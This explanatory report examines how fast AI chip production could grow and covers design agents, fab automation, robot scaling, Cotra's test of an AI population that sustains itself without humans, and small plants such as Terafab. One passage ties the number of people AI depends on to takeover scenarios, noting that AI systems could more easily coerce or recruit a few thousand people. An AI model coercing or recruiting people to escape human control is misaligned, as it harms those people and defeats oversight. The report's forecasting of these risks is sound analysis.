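Three companies lead the market for chip design software, and all three were selling AI agents for chip design by mid-2026. Cadence bought the startup ChipStack in November 2025 and released a first AI agent by February, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design*. Cadence claimed productivity gains of up to tenfold in writing designs, planning tests and fixing errors, according to the announcement in I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*. By June, Cadence was calling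 a new version fully autonomous. Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* reports that Nvidia's engineers will each use it to run hundreds of simulations.

Synopsys (2026) followed in July with an agent, developed with Nvidia, that breaks a verification goal into tasks and directs more specialised agents until the tests cover enough of the design. Burke (2026) reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that Synopsys claims this produces checked RTL up to 50 times faster. Siemens, the third company, added agents that check their own work.

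These are sellers' claims about their own products, and "up to" may describe the best case. Nvidia isn't neutral either, since all three companies build their agents on its software. Even if the claims are right, other steps would soon limit the gain. If verification takes half of a 12-month design project, making it 50 times faster would cut the project to a little over six months, and making it instant would save only four more days. The first wafers would still spend around 100 days in the fab.

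There is much less public evidence about AI inside fabs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how much is left to automate. Lee expects that machines already do most routine tasks and that people are there mainly to fix the machines, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra wants someone to work out, step by step, how automated TSMC is now. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell whether AI is changing anything.

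Even without robots, AI could help fabs by giving inexperienced workers expert advice. A shortage of experienced installers can delay production by up to a year, as happened at TSMC's first Arizona fab. If AI systems could guide new technicians well enough to make up for the shortage, a company's first fab in a new country might open much sooner. But advice to fab staff wouldn't get them more EUV machines, which may be the tighter limit by the end of the decade.

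### How fast factories could multiply

*The industrial explosion* estimates how fast physical production could grow once AI can do nearly all cognitive work. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides this growth into three phases. First, AI systems direct human workers, then robots build more robots, and eventually tiny machines assemble products atom by atom.

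*The industrial explosion* estimates that AI might raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. It assumes that each worker becomes twice as productive and firms three times as productive, with the rest coming from people who move into physical work. Two studies of worker performance imply that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, slightly less than the doubling assumed for every worker. A fab would probably gain less than other workplaces because its machines set the pace of work.

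For the robot phase, the essay compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value (the essay gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same). If all of that output were factories and machines, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already uses. According to the essay, better management by AI would probably shorten this to a year or less.

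This calculation leaves out compounding. If new factories started producing immediately, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years instead of two, even with no gain in productivity. But factories take time to build, which lengthens the doubling time. The essay also gives inconsistent estimates, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. Either would be faster than the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which took six years.

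Fabs appear to take longer than the average factory to produce output worth as much as they cost to build. Epoch AI's component estimates imply that AI chip designers paid roughly $15,000 per advanced wafer in 2025. At that price, a $20 billion fab starting 30,000 wafers a month would sell about $5.4 billion of wafers a year. Its sales would take almost four years to equal its construction cost, not counting the cost of materials or power.

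An automated economy could still add fabs faster than that by using the output of other industries to build them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could grow as a whole. Binder uses input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. In this model, output doubles roughly every year without construction delays, and in well under two years with them.

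If robots could staff factories and the economy reinvested half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder argues that today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. It therefore consumes about four fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out capital.

Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because robots and chips make up a small share of total output. This reasoning works well for the economy in general, but less well for a forecast of AI chips. The US tables cover an industry that makes few of the leading chips, and a shortage of one kind of machine can hold back fabs while everything else grows.

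The years it takes to build a fab make annual doubling expensive but don't rule it out. If each fab takes three years to start producing, output that doubles every year will grow eightfold in that time, so builders would always need seven times the existing capacity under construction. If output doubled every two years, they would need 1.8 times the existing capacity under construction.

Binder also models the start of the boom, when few robots exist and investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods rise at first, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. So even on Binder's assumptions, chip supply probably wouldn't jump in the first year or two after AI became capable of the work.

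*The industrial explosion* predicts that growth will speed up as companies get better at making robots. If they learn at the rate of the economy as a whole, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and their number doubles every six or seven weeks.

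The essay uses animals to suggest how much faster this could get. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so machines with some kind of brain can in principle copy themselves that quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that this proves fast doubling is physically possible, but calls it weak evidence about AI, since fruit flies don't make lithography machines. The learning curves aren't much better as evidence when extended so far, because the essay's most aggressive extrapolation gives a robot doubling time of less than a second.

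Many economists doubt that growth will speed up this much. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says their main argument is that the richest economies have grown about 2% a year for over a century, and that electricity, television and computers did not raise that rate. People who expect faster growth reply that 2% is very fast by historical standards, since growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. They attribute the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and those ideas helped feed more people. The loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they got richer, but AI and robots could restart it if companies can manufacture them.

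### An AI population without people

The estimates so far assume people can fill in wherever machines fail. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a harder test, in which every human suddenly dies and the AI population has to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely.

AI would first have to keep itself running. Robots would need to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. The chips might work for years, but only if they had power.

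The AI systems could then make more copies for a while by improving their own software. Once they could find no more improvements, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would also need replacements for scarce materials and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

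In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she expects AI systems to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two they might run the whole process of making their own chips.

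AI systems could have all the necessary abilities without being self-sufficient, if people still ran the power plants and nobody had built enough robots. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency therefore includes deployment. She doubts deployment would lag behind ability by more than a couple of years, because chipmakers and AI companies like new technology and don't face the heavy regulation of many consumer industries. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could do the supplier's work itself.

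That last step seems optimistic. ASML alone depends on thousands of suppliers, and some of their parts, such as the mirrors from Zeiss, are extremely hard to make. An AI company could buy or replace a few of these suppliers, but probably not thousands within a couple of years.

In a later essay on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages in the automation of any sector:

- At *adequacy*, machines can just barely produce something without people. Removing all the people would still be a disaster for output, but it would no longer fall to zero.
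- At *parity*, removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people.
- At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner only gets in a computer's way.

No major sector has reached adequacy. Farm machines do most of the work in a field, for example, but they still need people to operate them. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years later, then supremacy within another year. AI systems at that point would need far less data to learn new skills, including those for mining and chipmaking. Adequacy in AI production would then depend mainly on installing enough AI systems and robots.

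It may be hard to tell when AI production reaches adequacy, because no company would hand a working fab to machines that could barely run it. Adequacy also isn't quite enough for self-sufficiency, because production has to replace the chips that fail. With a stock of 20 million H100e and 5% of chips failing each year, automated plants would need to make a million H100e a year, about 8% of output in 2025. If 20% failed each year, they would need to make four million, or about 31%. If they made fewer, the stock would shrink until failures matched production, though better software might still keep the number of AI copies growing for a time.

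### Robot bodies and robot brains

In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. The two agree fairly closely about what AI will be able to do on a computer and disagree mostly about robots.

Lee doesn't think today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object with the right amount of force. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't have sensors that could record the data needed to teach a robot such skills. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots can use other sensors instead. Self-driving cars, for example, use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

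Cotra suspects that robots are not very useful now mainly because the AI controlling them is not capable enough. Binder gives some good evidence for this. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have also used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have done farm work and welding with a prosthesis that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such simple tools, a capable AI presumably could too.

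This doesn't show that a robot could do every job in a fab, since those examples aren't a representative sample of fab work. A fairly direct test would be to have an experienced technician repair a lithography machine by remotely controlling a robot. If the technician could do it at a reasonable speed, the robot's hardware would be good enough and the remaining problem would be software.

### Repairs and robot numbers

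Even a robot with excellent hands would be of limited use if it broke down every week. Lee compares a million-dollar prototype that needs repairs after a few days with a human body, which can work for decades. His example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on university campuses. The robots worked well six years ago, when Lee wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship is much bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins have held them back.

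Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling each year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off. He thought reliability was much harder to predict, because Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago and nobody knew how long reaching 99.99% would take.

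Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend much, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which factories do use, takes about eight years to double.

If humanoid robots suddenly became useful, factories wouldn't be the main obstacle for long, because a Chinese manufacturer can build a factory in 6 to 9 months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and robots with more complex hands would need more reducers each.

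Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output in 2030 were between 1.5 and 10 million and then doubled every year, total production would pass 100 million between 2033 and 2036, and a billion between 2036 and 2039. Production would therefore reach between 100 million and a billion robots 6 to 12 years after the surge began. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the same range, so their manufacturing estimates aren't very different. Most of Lee's 50 years must come from the time it takes to get a good prototype, and from what robots still can't do afterwards.

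How long each robot lasts could matter as much as how many a factory makes. At a steady output of 10 million a year, the number of working robots would level off at 50 million if each lasted five years, but at only 5 million if each lasted six months.

### The long tail of jobs

Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised robots over humanoids, because a machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and lasts longer. Such a machine might do 95 to 99% of a job and leave a person to bring it parts or fix it when it jams. The company then has little reason to automate the rest. Similar gaps exist throughout the economy, including in mines, in forests and on telephone poles. If a fab needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the machines can't.

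Binder replies to such arguments that the work left to people limits growth less than one might think. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of people. This is a good reply if the question is how fast the economy can grow, but it doesn't help with Cotra's test, because without any people the one remaining task could stop the whole chain.

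Collier argued that companies have a strong incentive to automate a TSMC fab, but less reason to automate production of the thousands of obscure components further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these. Programmers once wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, whereas a single language model trained on very broad data learned to code, write essays and answer history questions. If robots develop the same way, nobody would have to build a special machine for each job.

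The analogy seems reasonable, but language models learned from text that already existed. Robots have no comparable data for most physical work, so someone has to collect it in factories and mines. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss this as a possible limit on AI progress in general. A system that learns from real-world failures must wait for them to happen, and they may endanger people nearby.

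Robots may also be unnecessary. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so bypass much of today's chip industry. Lee agrees that enough smart AI systems would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it could take decades. Epoch AI points out that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such technologies would be to build, even with a billion expert AI systems working on them. Until someone does, this possibility makes the forecast very uncertain and can't really support a particular date.

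### Knowledge that isn't written down

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could easily take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing a job and may never write down, so an AI that had read every textbook would lack it too.

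Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work would be profitable. She also said that future AI systems may be so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automating a fab would be very profitable, because it would save thousands of salaries but might not make the fab run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suggested that the difficulty of moving expertise out of Taiwan might be limiting construction.

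TSMC's experience in Arizona partly supports both of them. Money and new machines weren't enough to open the first fab on time, which fits Lee's view. But with help and training from Taiwan, the second is opening much faster. People can evidently pass on a lot of tacit knowledge in a few years if experts are available to teach it. If an AI system learned alongside them, its owner could also copy it to every other fab.

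Cotra's second reply is weaker for chipmaking than for most other work, because each complete trial takes around 100 days. AI systems could run many trials in parallel and probably learn more from each one. But if they needed ten rounds, each depending on the results of the last, the work would still take almost three years. It therefore matters a great deal whether TSMC, ASML and their suppliers let AI systems learn from their staff. They might be slow to allow this, because their staff's knowledge is much of what protects them from competitors.

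### How many people an AI population would need

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. One could measure how many people a given AI population still depends on and whether those people need special skills. The number matters for takeover scenarios because AI systems could more easily coerce or recruit a few thousand people than a few million.

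Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Very few of them work in the fabs that make AI processors. AI chips used about 38,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, and TSMC's first Arizona fab needs about 2,000 employees to make a planned 20,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, about 4,000 people could make all the wafers for AI processors. The others work on memory, equipment, chemicals, power, mining and transport, or supply the people who do. Fully automating these fabs would therefore hardly reduce the total.

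Human workers may still be needed after their skills no longer are. Cotra describes workers who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces and need no training because an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. This arrangement would also avoid much of the tacit knowledge problem, provided the AI had that knowledge.

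They disagree much more about how many people would be needed. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but that perhaps only thousands of them would have to be human. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He is confident only that it is far more than thousands, because the jobs that machines can't finish are scattered around the world.

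Both estimates are guesses. The answer also depends on what the AI population has to do. Keeping existing chips running for a few years would take far fewer people than building new fabs, and a smaller AI population could get by with fewer data centres and power plants.

### What would favour either side

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch over the next few years. Rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots would move Lee towards Cotra's view, especially if the robots became cheap and easy to repair. He would still count robots with fairly clumsy hands, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics improved quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will keep an essential role.

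Cotra doesn't think the robots have to be humanoid. She would look for better robotic hands and for machines of any kind taking over more of the work in fabs and power plants. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would forecast a later date for the robot path.

Production numbers alone could be misleading, as they are now, because most humanoids go to researchers and marketing departments. The number of robots companies reorder for the same job and the hours the robots work between repairs would be more informative.

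The best test of how much tacit knowledge matters may be for a company with no experience of leading-edge chips to open a fab with AI advice and newly trained human workers, without hiring experts from TSMC. If the fab reached a good yield within a year or two, Lee's story about the missing workers would be much less convincing. If it had the same machines as TSMC and still couldn't make working chips after five years, Cotra's ten-year forecast would look much too short.

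## What a small independent chip plant could supply

A company opening its first fab would probably start small, perhaps with a few hundred to a few thousand wafers a month. A modern leading-edge fab, or one phase of a larger one, starts around 20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. "Independent" can mean several things:

- *Ownership*: someone outside the established chipmakers, such as an AI developer, controls the plant.
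- *Freedom from outside customers and foundries*: the owner uses all the chips itself and needs no other company to make or package them.
- *Freedom from outside supplies*: the plant can keep running without buying machines, parts or materials.

Many companies could afford to own a small plant, but becoming independent of foundries is much harder because an AI chip also needs memory and packaging. Every advanced plant, including TSMC's, depends on outside supplies.

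### A thousand wafers a month

The following is arithmetic for an imaginary plant that makes H100-class processor dies:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × good dies per wafer

With 1,000 wafers a month and the 28 flawless dies per wafer from the earlier yield example, the plant makes 336,000 chips a year. That is about 2% of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e could run 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per H100e. At that rate, the chips this plant makes in a year could run about 5 million digital workers. Epoch AI's 90% interval gives 0.8 to 625 workers per H100e, or between 280,000 and 210 million workers on a year's chips.

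If the chips lasted five years, the number in use would level off at about 1.7 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the plant's share of world production would shrink quickly if it didn't expand. Its annual output would equal 2.6% of the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, but only about 0.2% of sales in 2028 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

A new plant would also start with fewer than 28 good dies per wafer. At 0.5 defects per cm², it would get about one flawless die from each wafer, or 12 sellable ones if it switched off faulty blocks as Nvidia does. At 12 per wafer, it would make 144,000 slightly weaker chips a year, enough for about 2 million digital workers at Epoch AI's central ratio. If it reached 0.1 defects per cm² and still sold the partly faulty dies, it would make 552,000 chips a year.

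### The same plant with older technology

Nvidia's earlier chips show roughly how much performance a plant would lose by using an older process. The A100, made at 7 nm, and the V100, made at 12 nm, both have dies about as large as the H100's, so a wafer holds nearly the same number. The table uses Nvidia's published 16-bit arithmetic speeds and power ratings, and again assumes 1,000 wafers a month with 28 good dies on each.

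| Chip | Speed compared with an H100 | Energy per operation | H100e per year | Digital workers (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 5 nm family | 1 | 1 | 336,000 | 4.9 million (280,000 to 210 million) |
| A100, 7 nm | 0.32 | 1.8 | 106,000 | 1.5 million (88,000 to 66 million) |
| V100, 12 nm | 0.13 | 3.4 | 42,000 | 620,000 (35,000 to 27 million) |

To match the H100-class plant, a 7 nm plant would have to start about 3,200 wafers a month and a 12 nm plant about 7,900.

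The table probably overstates the penalty, because a new 7 nm chip could copy some of Nvidia's later design improvements. The penalty is also smaller for work that depends on memory, since the 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100 and about 60% of its bandwidth. Long-running agents with most of their context in the cache might run fairly well on an A100.

The 7 nm row is especially relevant to a newcomer because that node doesn't require EUV machines. The comparison soon stops being useful below 12 nm-class performance. A plant could still make working chips, but a large model would need so many that power and communication between them would become the main problem.

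### Memory and packaging

The 336,000 chips need 80 GB of HBM each, or about 27 million GB in total. At the 2025 price of roughly $15 per gigabyte, this would cost about $400 million a year, assuming a supplier was willing to sell it.

Making the memory would take a second production line about as large as the first. Patel's figures for a gigawatt of Rubin chips imply 2.8 memory wafers for each logic wafer, while Bernstein analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware put the ratio at only 0.6 for a similar system. The imaginary plant would therefore need between 600 and 2,800 memory wafers a month. The number is probably below the top of that range, because an H100 carries much less memory than newer chips. By comparison, a modern DRAM fab usually starts 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month.

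Experience making logic chips would only partly help with making and stacking the memory dies. The owner could use ordinary DDR5 instead, but each chip would then generate text much more slowly.

Packaging is the easiest of the three to imagine at this scale. Assuming one packaging wafer holds 20 finished chips, 28,000 chips a month would require 1,400 packaging wafers, or 2% of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025. One phase of an advanced packaging plant costs $2 to $3.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, though a normal phase would be far larger than necessary.

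An older process requires more memory for the same computing power. The 7 nm plant would have to make over a million A100-class chips a year to match 336,000 H100s. At 80 GB per chip, they would need 85 million GB of memory.

Technology therefore seems to limit such a plant more than size does. A thousand wafers a month is enough to matter to a single developer if the plant has a good process, a good yield and a supply of HBM. With that technology, the owner could make ten times as many chips by buying more of the same machines. A plant limited to 12 nm would need about eight times as many wafers to catch up, and no number of wafers could make up for a lack of HBM. Size matters more for the plant's effect on the world total, which would be small either way.

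### Why small advanced plants are rare

A fab needs at least one machine of every type, however few wafers it starts. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 3 nm fab starting 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month has 80 to 100 lithography scanners, hundreds of machines each for etching, deposition and photoresist, and over 100 for measurement and inspection.

A small plant quickly gets expensive because it would leave even one EUV machine mostly idle. If each wafer needs 15 EUV passes, 1,000 wafers a month require 180,000 passes a year. Patel estimates that one machine can do about 590,000, so the plant's only EUV machine would be busy less than a third of the time, or 6% of the time at 200 wafers a month. The next table spreads the cost of a $340 million machine over five years.

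| Wafers per month | Share of the EUV machine's capacity used | EUV machine cost per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 6% | $28,000 |
| 1,000 | 31% | $5,700 |
| 3,300 | 100% | $1,700 |

The same thing happens with dozens of other machines, and buying a spare of each in case of breakdowns would double the cost.

A small plant also has fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of developing its process. Development takes five years or more and billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware argues that only the transistor design is easy to license. The rest of the process consists of hundreds of steps that engineers have to adjust to each other in a working fab. If development costs $5 billion and the plant makes 60,000 wafers over five years, that adds about $83,000 to the cost of each wafer.

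All this would ruin a company that sold ordinary chips, but an AI developer might be able to bear it. Suppose manufacturing costs $75,000 per wafer, five times what AI chip designers paid for advanced wafers in 2025. Adding the $83,000 gives $158,000, or about $5,600 for each of 28 good dies. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour brings in that much in four months. Memory, packaging and servers cost extra, but a developer that could not buy enough chips at any price might still think the plant worthwhile.

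If each wafer yielded only one good die, however, each chip would cost $158,000, more than five years of renting it out at that rent could bring in. Whether a small plant makes economic sense therefore depends much more on yield than on how much its machines sit idle, and low volume makes yield harder to improve.

This may be why newcomers have usually had help. Tom's Hardware notes that new foundries in recent decades were spun off from large chipmakers, backed by governments or aimed at niche markets.

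### Small and fast fabs so far

Japan's Minimal Fab is an attempt to make a chip plant physically small. Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*, describe machines 29 cm wide and 144 cm tall that process wafers half an inch across. Each machine keeps its own wafers clean, so the plant needs no cleanroom. The researchers aimed to cut the investment to a thousandth of a normal fab's, for customers who want small numbers of many kinds of chip.

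The project produced working devices. Its developers made simple transistors in 2013, then CMOS circuits (the type used in nearly all modern chips) and a basic test circuit in 2015, according to Nanoindustry. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports that the Japanese space agency used one of the project's systems to make prototype circuits for spacecraft. A system cost at least $5.8 million in 2020, according to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020).

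None of this is close to an AI chip. An H100 die is more than six times as large as a whole half-inch wafer, and a thousand of these wafers have less silicon than two ordinary 300 mm wafers. The plants are also not fully self-contained. Frost & Sullivan notes that users sometimes send wafers to conventional fabs for deposition. Hara once predicted that half-inch and 300 mm wafers would divide the market about equally. Shen reports in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that the Japanese government has instead revived the technology to train engineers.

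Atomic Semi is an American startup with a similar idea. Sam Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded it to build small, fast fabs with machines of its own design. Zeloof had earlier made chips with about a hundred transistors in his parents' garage, but an H100 has 80 billion. It's hard to judge from outside how far the company has got.

One attraction for small producers is to write patterns directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons. This needs no masks, so engineers can change a design in a day, and the beam can draw very fine lines. But it draws them one at a time:

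writing time = dose × area ÷ beam current

If the photoresist needs 100 microcoulombs per cm² and the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, a 100-nanoampere electron beam would take about 98 hours to write one layer. An EUV machine takes under a minute. Writing the 15 finest layers on 1,000 wafers a month would take about 2,000 electron-beam machines running day and night. The Dutch company Mapper tried to speed this up with thousands of parallel beams, but it went bankrupt in 2018. Electron beams remain useful for making masks and prototypes.

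The most serious newcomer is Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing. It licensed a 2 nm transistor design from IBM and built a fab in Hokkaido. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Rapidus had EUV machines running and a 2 nm prototype, and was talking to about 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to buying in volume. Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month in 2027 and later reach 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

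Rapidus processes wafers one at a time at every step, whereas other fabs process many in batches at some steps. This gives engineers more data on each wafer and makes it easier to switch between products, although Tom's Hardware points out that some machines then process fewer wafers per hour. If Rapidus gets a good yield at 6,000 wafers a month, that will be the best evidence yet that an advanced fab can start fairly small. It will be weaker evidence that a private company could do the same, because Rapidus has government backing.

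A prototype line can be smaller than these commercial fabs because nobody expects it to earn money. Tesla is building one near Austin, Texas. Elon Musk expects it to cost about $3 billion and handle "maybe a few thousand wafers per month", according to a Reuters article that Nenni reposted in *Elon Musk lays out Terafab AI chip project plan*. At 3,000 wafers per month, that is $1 million per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with $1.25 to $1.75 million for a full-size 2 nm fab. A small line should cost more per wafer of capacity than a large one, so either the budget is too low or the line won't include every step of an advanced process.

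### Terafab

Tesla's line is the first part of Terafab, a joint project with SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. According to its website, Terafab will combine "logic, memory and advanced packaging under one roof". It is meant to make chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots and for data centres in space. The plans are large in scale, but Terafab is the clearest case so far of an AI developer trying to stop depending on foundries.

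*Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026) relays a Korean report that Musk first looked for a faster way by trying to buy plants from Intel, TSMC and Micron, and that all three refused. Intel then joined the Terafab project in April 2026. Terafab expects to use Intel's next process, 14A, probably under a licence, but the companies haven't published the terms.

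Tesla broke ground on the research line the same month. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* reports that SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the machines another six. On that schedule, the line could process its first wafers around the start of 2028, and the EUV machine may arrive before its cleanroom is ready.

Work on the main site in Grimes County, Texas, began in October 2026, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. The first phase has a budget of $16.8 billion and should create at least 3,000 jobs. Up to four phases could bring the total to between $55 billion and $119 billion.

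Musk is targeting volume production in the second half of 2028. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him calling the schedule "very aggressive" and saying it has "big error bars". SemiAnalysis expects the main fab to start in late 2029 and reach volume in mid-2030, which is close to the time Wei says a new fab normally takes. TSMC has a more cautious schedule for a plant it has proposed in the next county, where construction would begin in 2027 and commercial production in 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*.

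The plans for Terafab's eventual size are hard to reconcile with its budget. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reported that the project had informally told equipment makers it was planning for about 700,000 memory wafers and more than 300,000 logic wafers a month. The memory output would match Samsung's entire DRAM capacity. The table compares these plans with the announced budgets and with Musk's aim of producing a terawatt of computing capacity every year. The estimates in the first three rows assume that a logic fab costs $30 billion for every 20,000 wafers of monthly capacity, and a memory fab $20 billion for every 150,000.

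| Goal | Wafers per month | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase | About 11,000, if all logic | $16.8 billion, announced |
| All four phases | About 79,000, if all logic | Up to $119 billion, announced |
| Plan described to suppliers | 300,000 logic and 700,000 memory | About $550 billion |
| One terawatt a year, from Bernstein's wafer counts | 2.1 million logic and 1.3 million memory | Over $4 trillion |

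The first phase's budget could therefore pay for about half of a normal leading-edge fab, with nothing left for memory or packaging. Even a million wafers a month would supply far less than a terawatt. Bernstein's figures imply that 300,000 logic wafers a month are enough for about 14% of a terawatt, and Patel's wafer counts imply about 5%.

Chipmaking machines may be harder to get than money. If each logic fab needs 100 scanners, producing 300,000 wafers a month would take about 1,500. ASML shipped 179 EUV and advanced deep-ultraviolet scanners in 2025, so Terafab would need over eight years of that output for logic alone. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted by Jacobs (2026) in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*, thinks a new customer probably waits a couple of years for its first EUV machine. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have agreed to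 deliver sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, reports that suppliers and analysts doubt the schedule and the demand.

Combining everything on one site could make development faster. Terafab also plans to make its own masks there, and hopes to cut the time for developing a new chip from six to nine months to a few weeks, according to *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). Making masks on site would save some time. But finishing a chip with 80 patterned layers in four weeks means completing almost three layers a day, while an ordinary fab takes a day or more for each. Wafers could move that fast only if they hardly ever waited for a machine, which means keeping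 many machines idle. That might suit a research line, where fast results matter more than high output, but it would be very expensive at a million wafers a month.

If Terafab meets its own goals, its owners will control the plant and use most of its chips themselves. Musk has rejected letting TSMC run it, writing "we will build and run the fab" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). The owners would still depend on Intel for the process and on other companies for nearly all the equipment and materials. The project has approached Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for machines and is working with suppliers of pipes, polishing slurries and cleaning chemicals. Meanwhile, Musk's companies are buying more chips from Nvidia, with a cluster of 440,000 Rubin chips planned.

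Terafab could still be useful if it never reached a million wafers a month. At 28 H100-sized dies per wafer, 11,000 wafers a month would yield 3.7 million dies a year, which is over a quarter of the number of H100-equivalents sold in 2025. Chips made on a newer process would also be faster than an H100. However, Terafab would still need a source of memory, and many of the dies would go into cars and robots.

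### What every plant has to import

A plant that lost its outside suppliers could keep running for a while on its stocks. The table gives rough guesses at how long it could run without new deliveries of each input, based on how bulky and perishable the input is. Actual stocks vary a lot between companies.

| Input | What it does | Time before a shortage hurts production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | Carry out each step | Years, if someone maintains them |
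| Spare parts | Replace worn lasers, mirrors, pumps and valves | Weeks to months |
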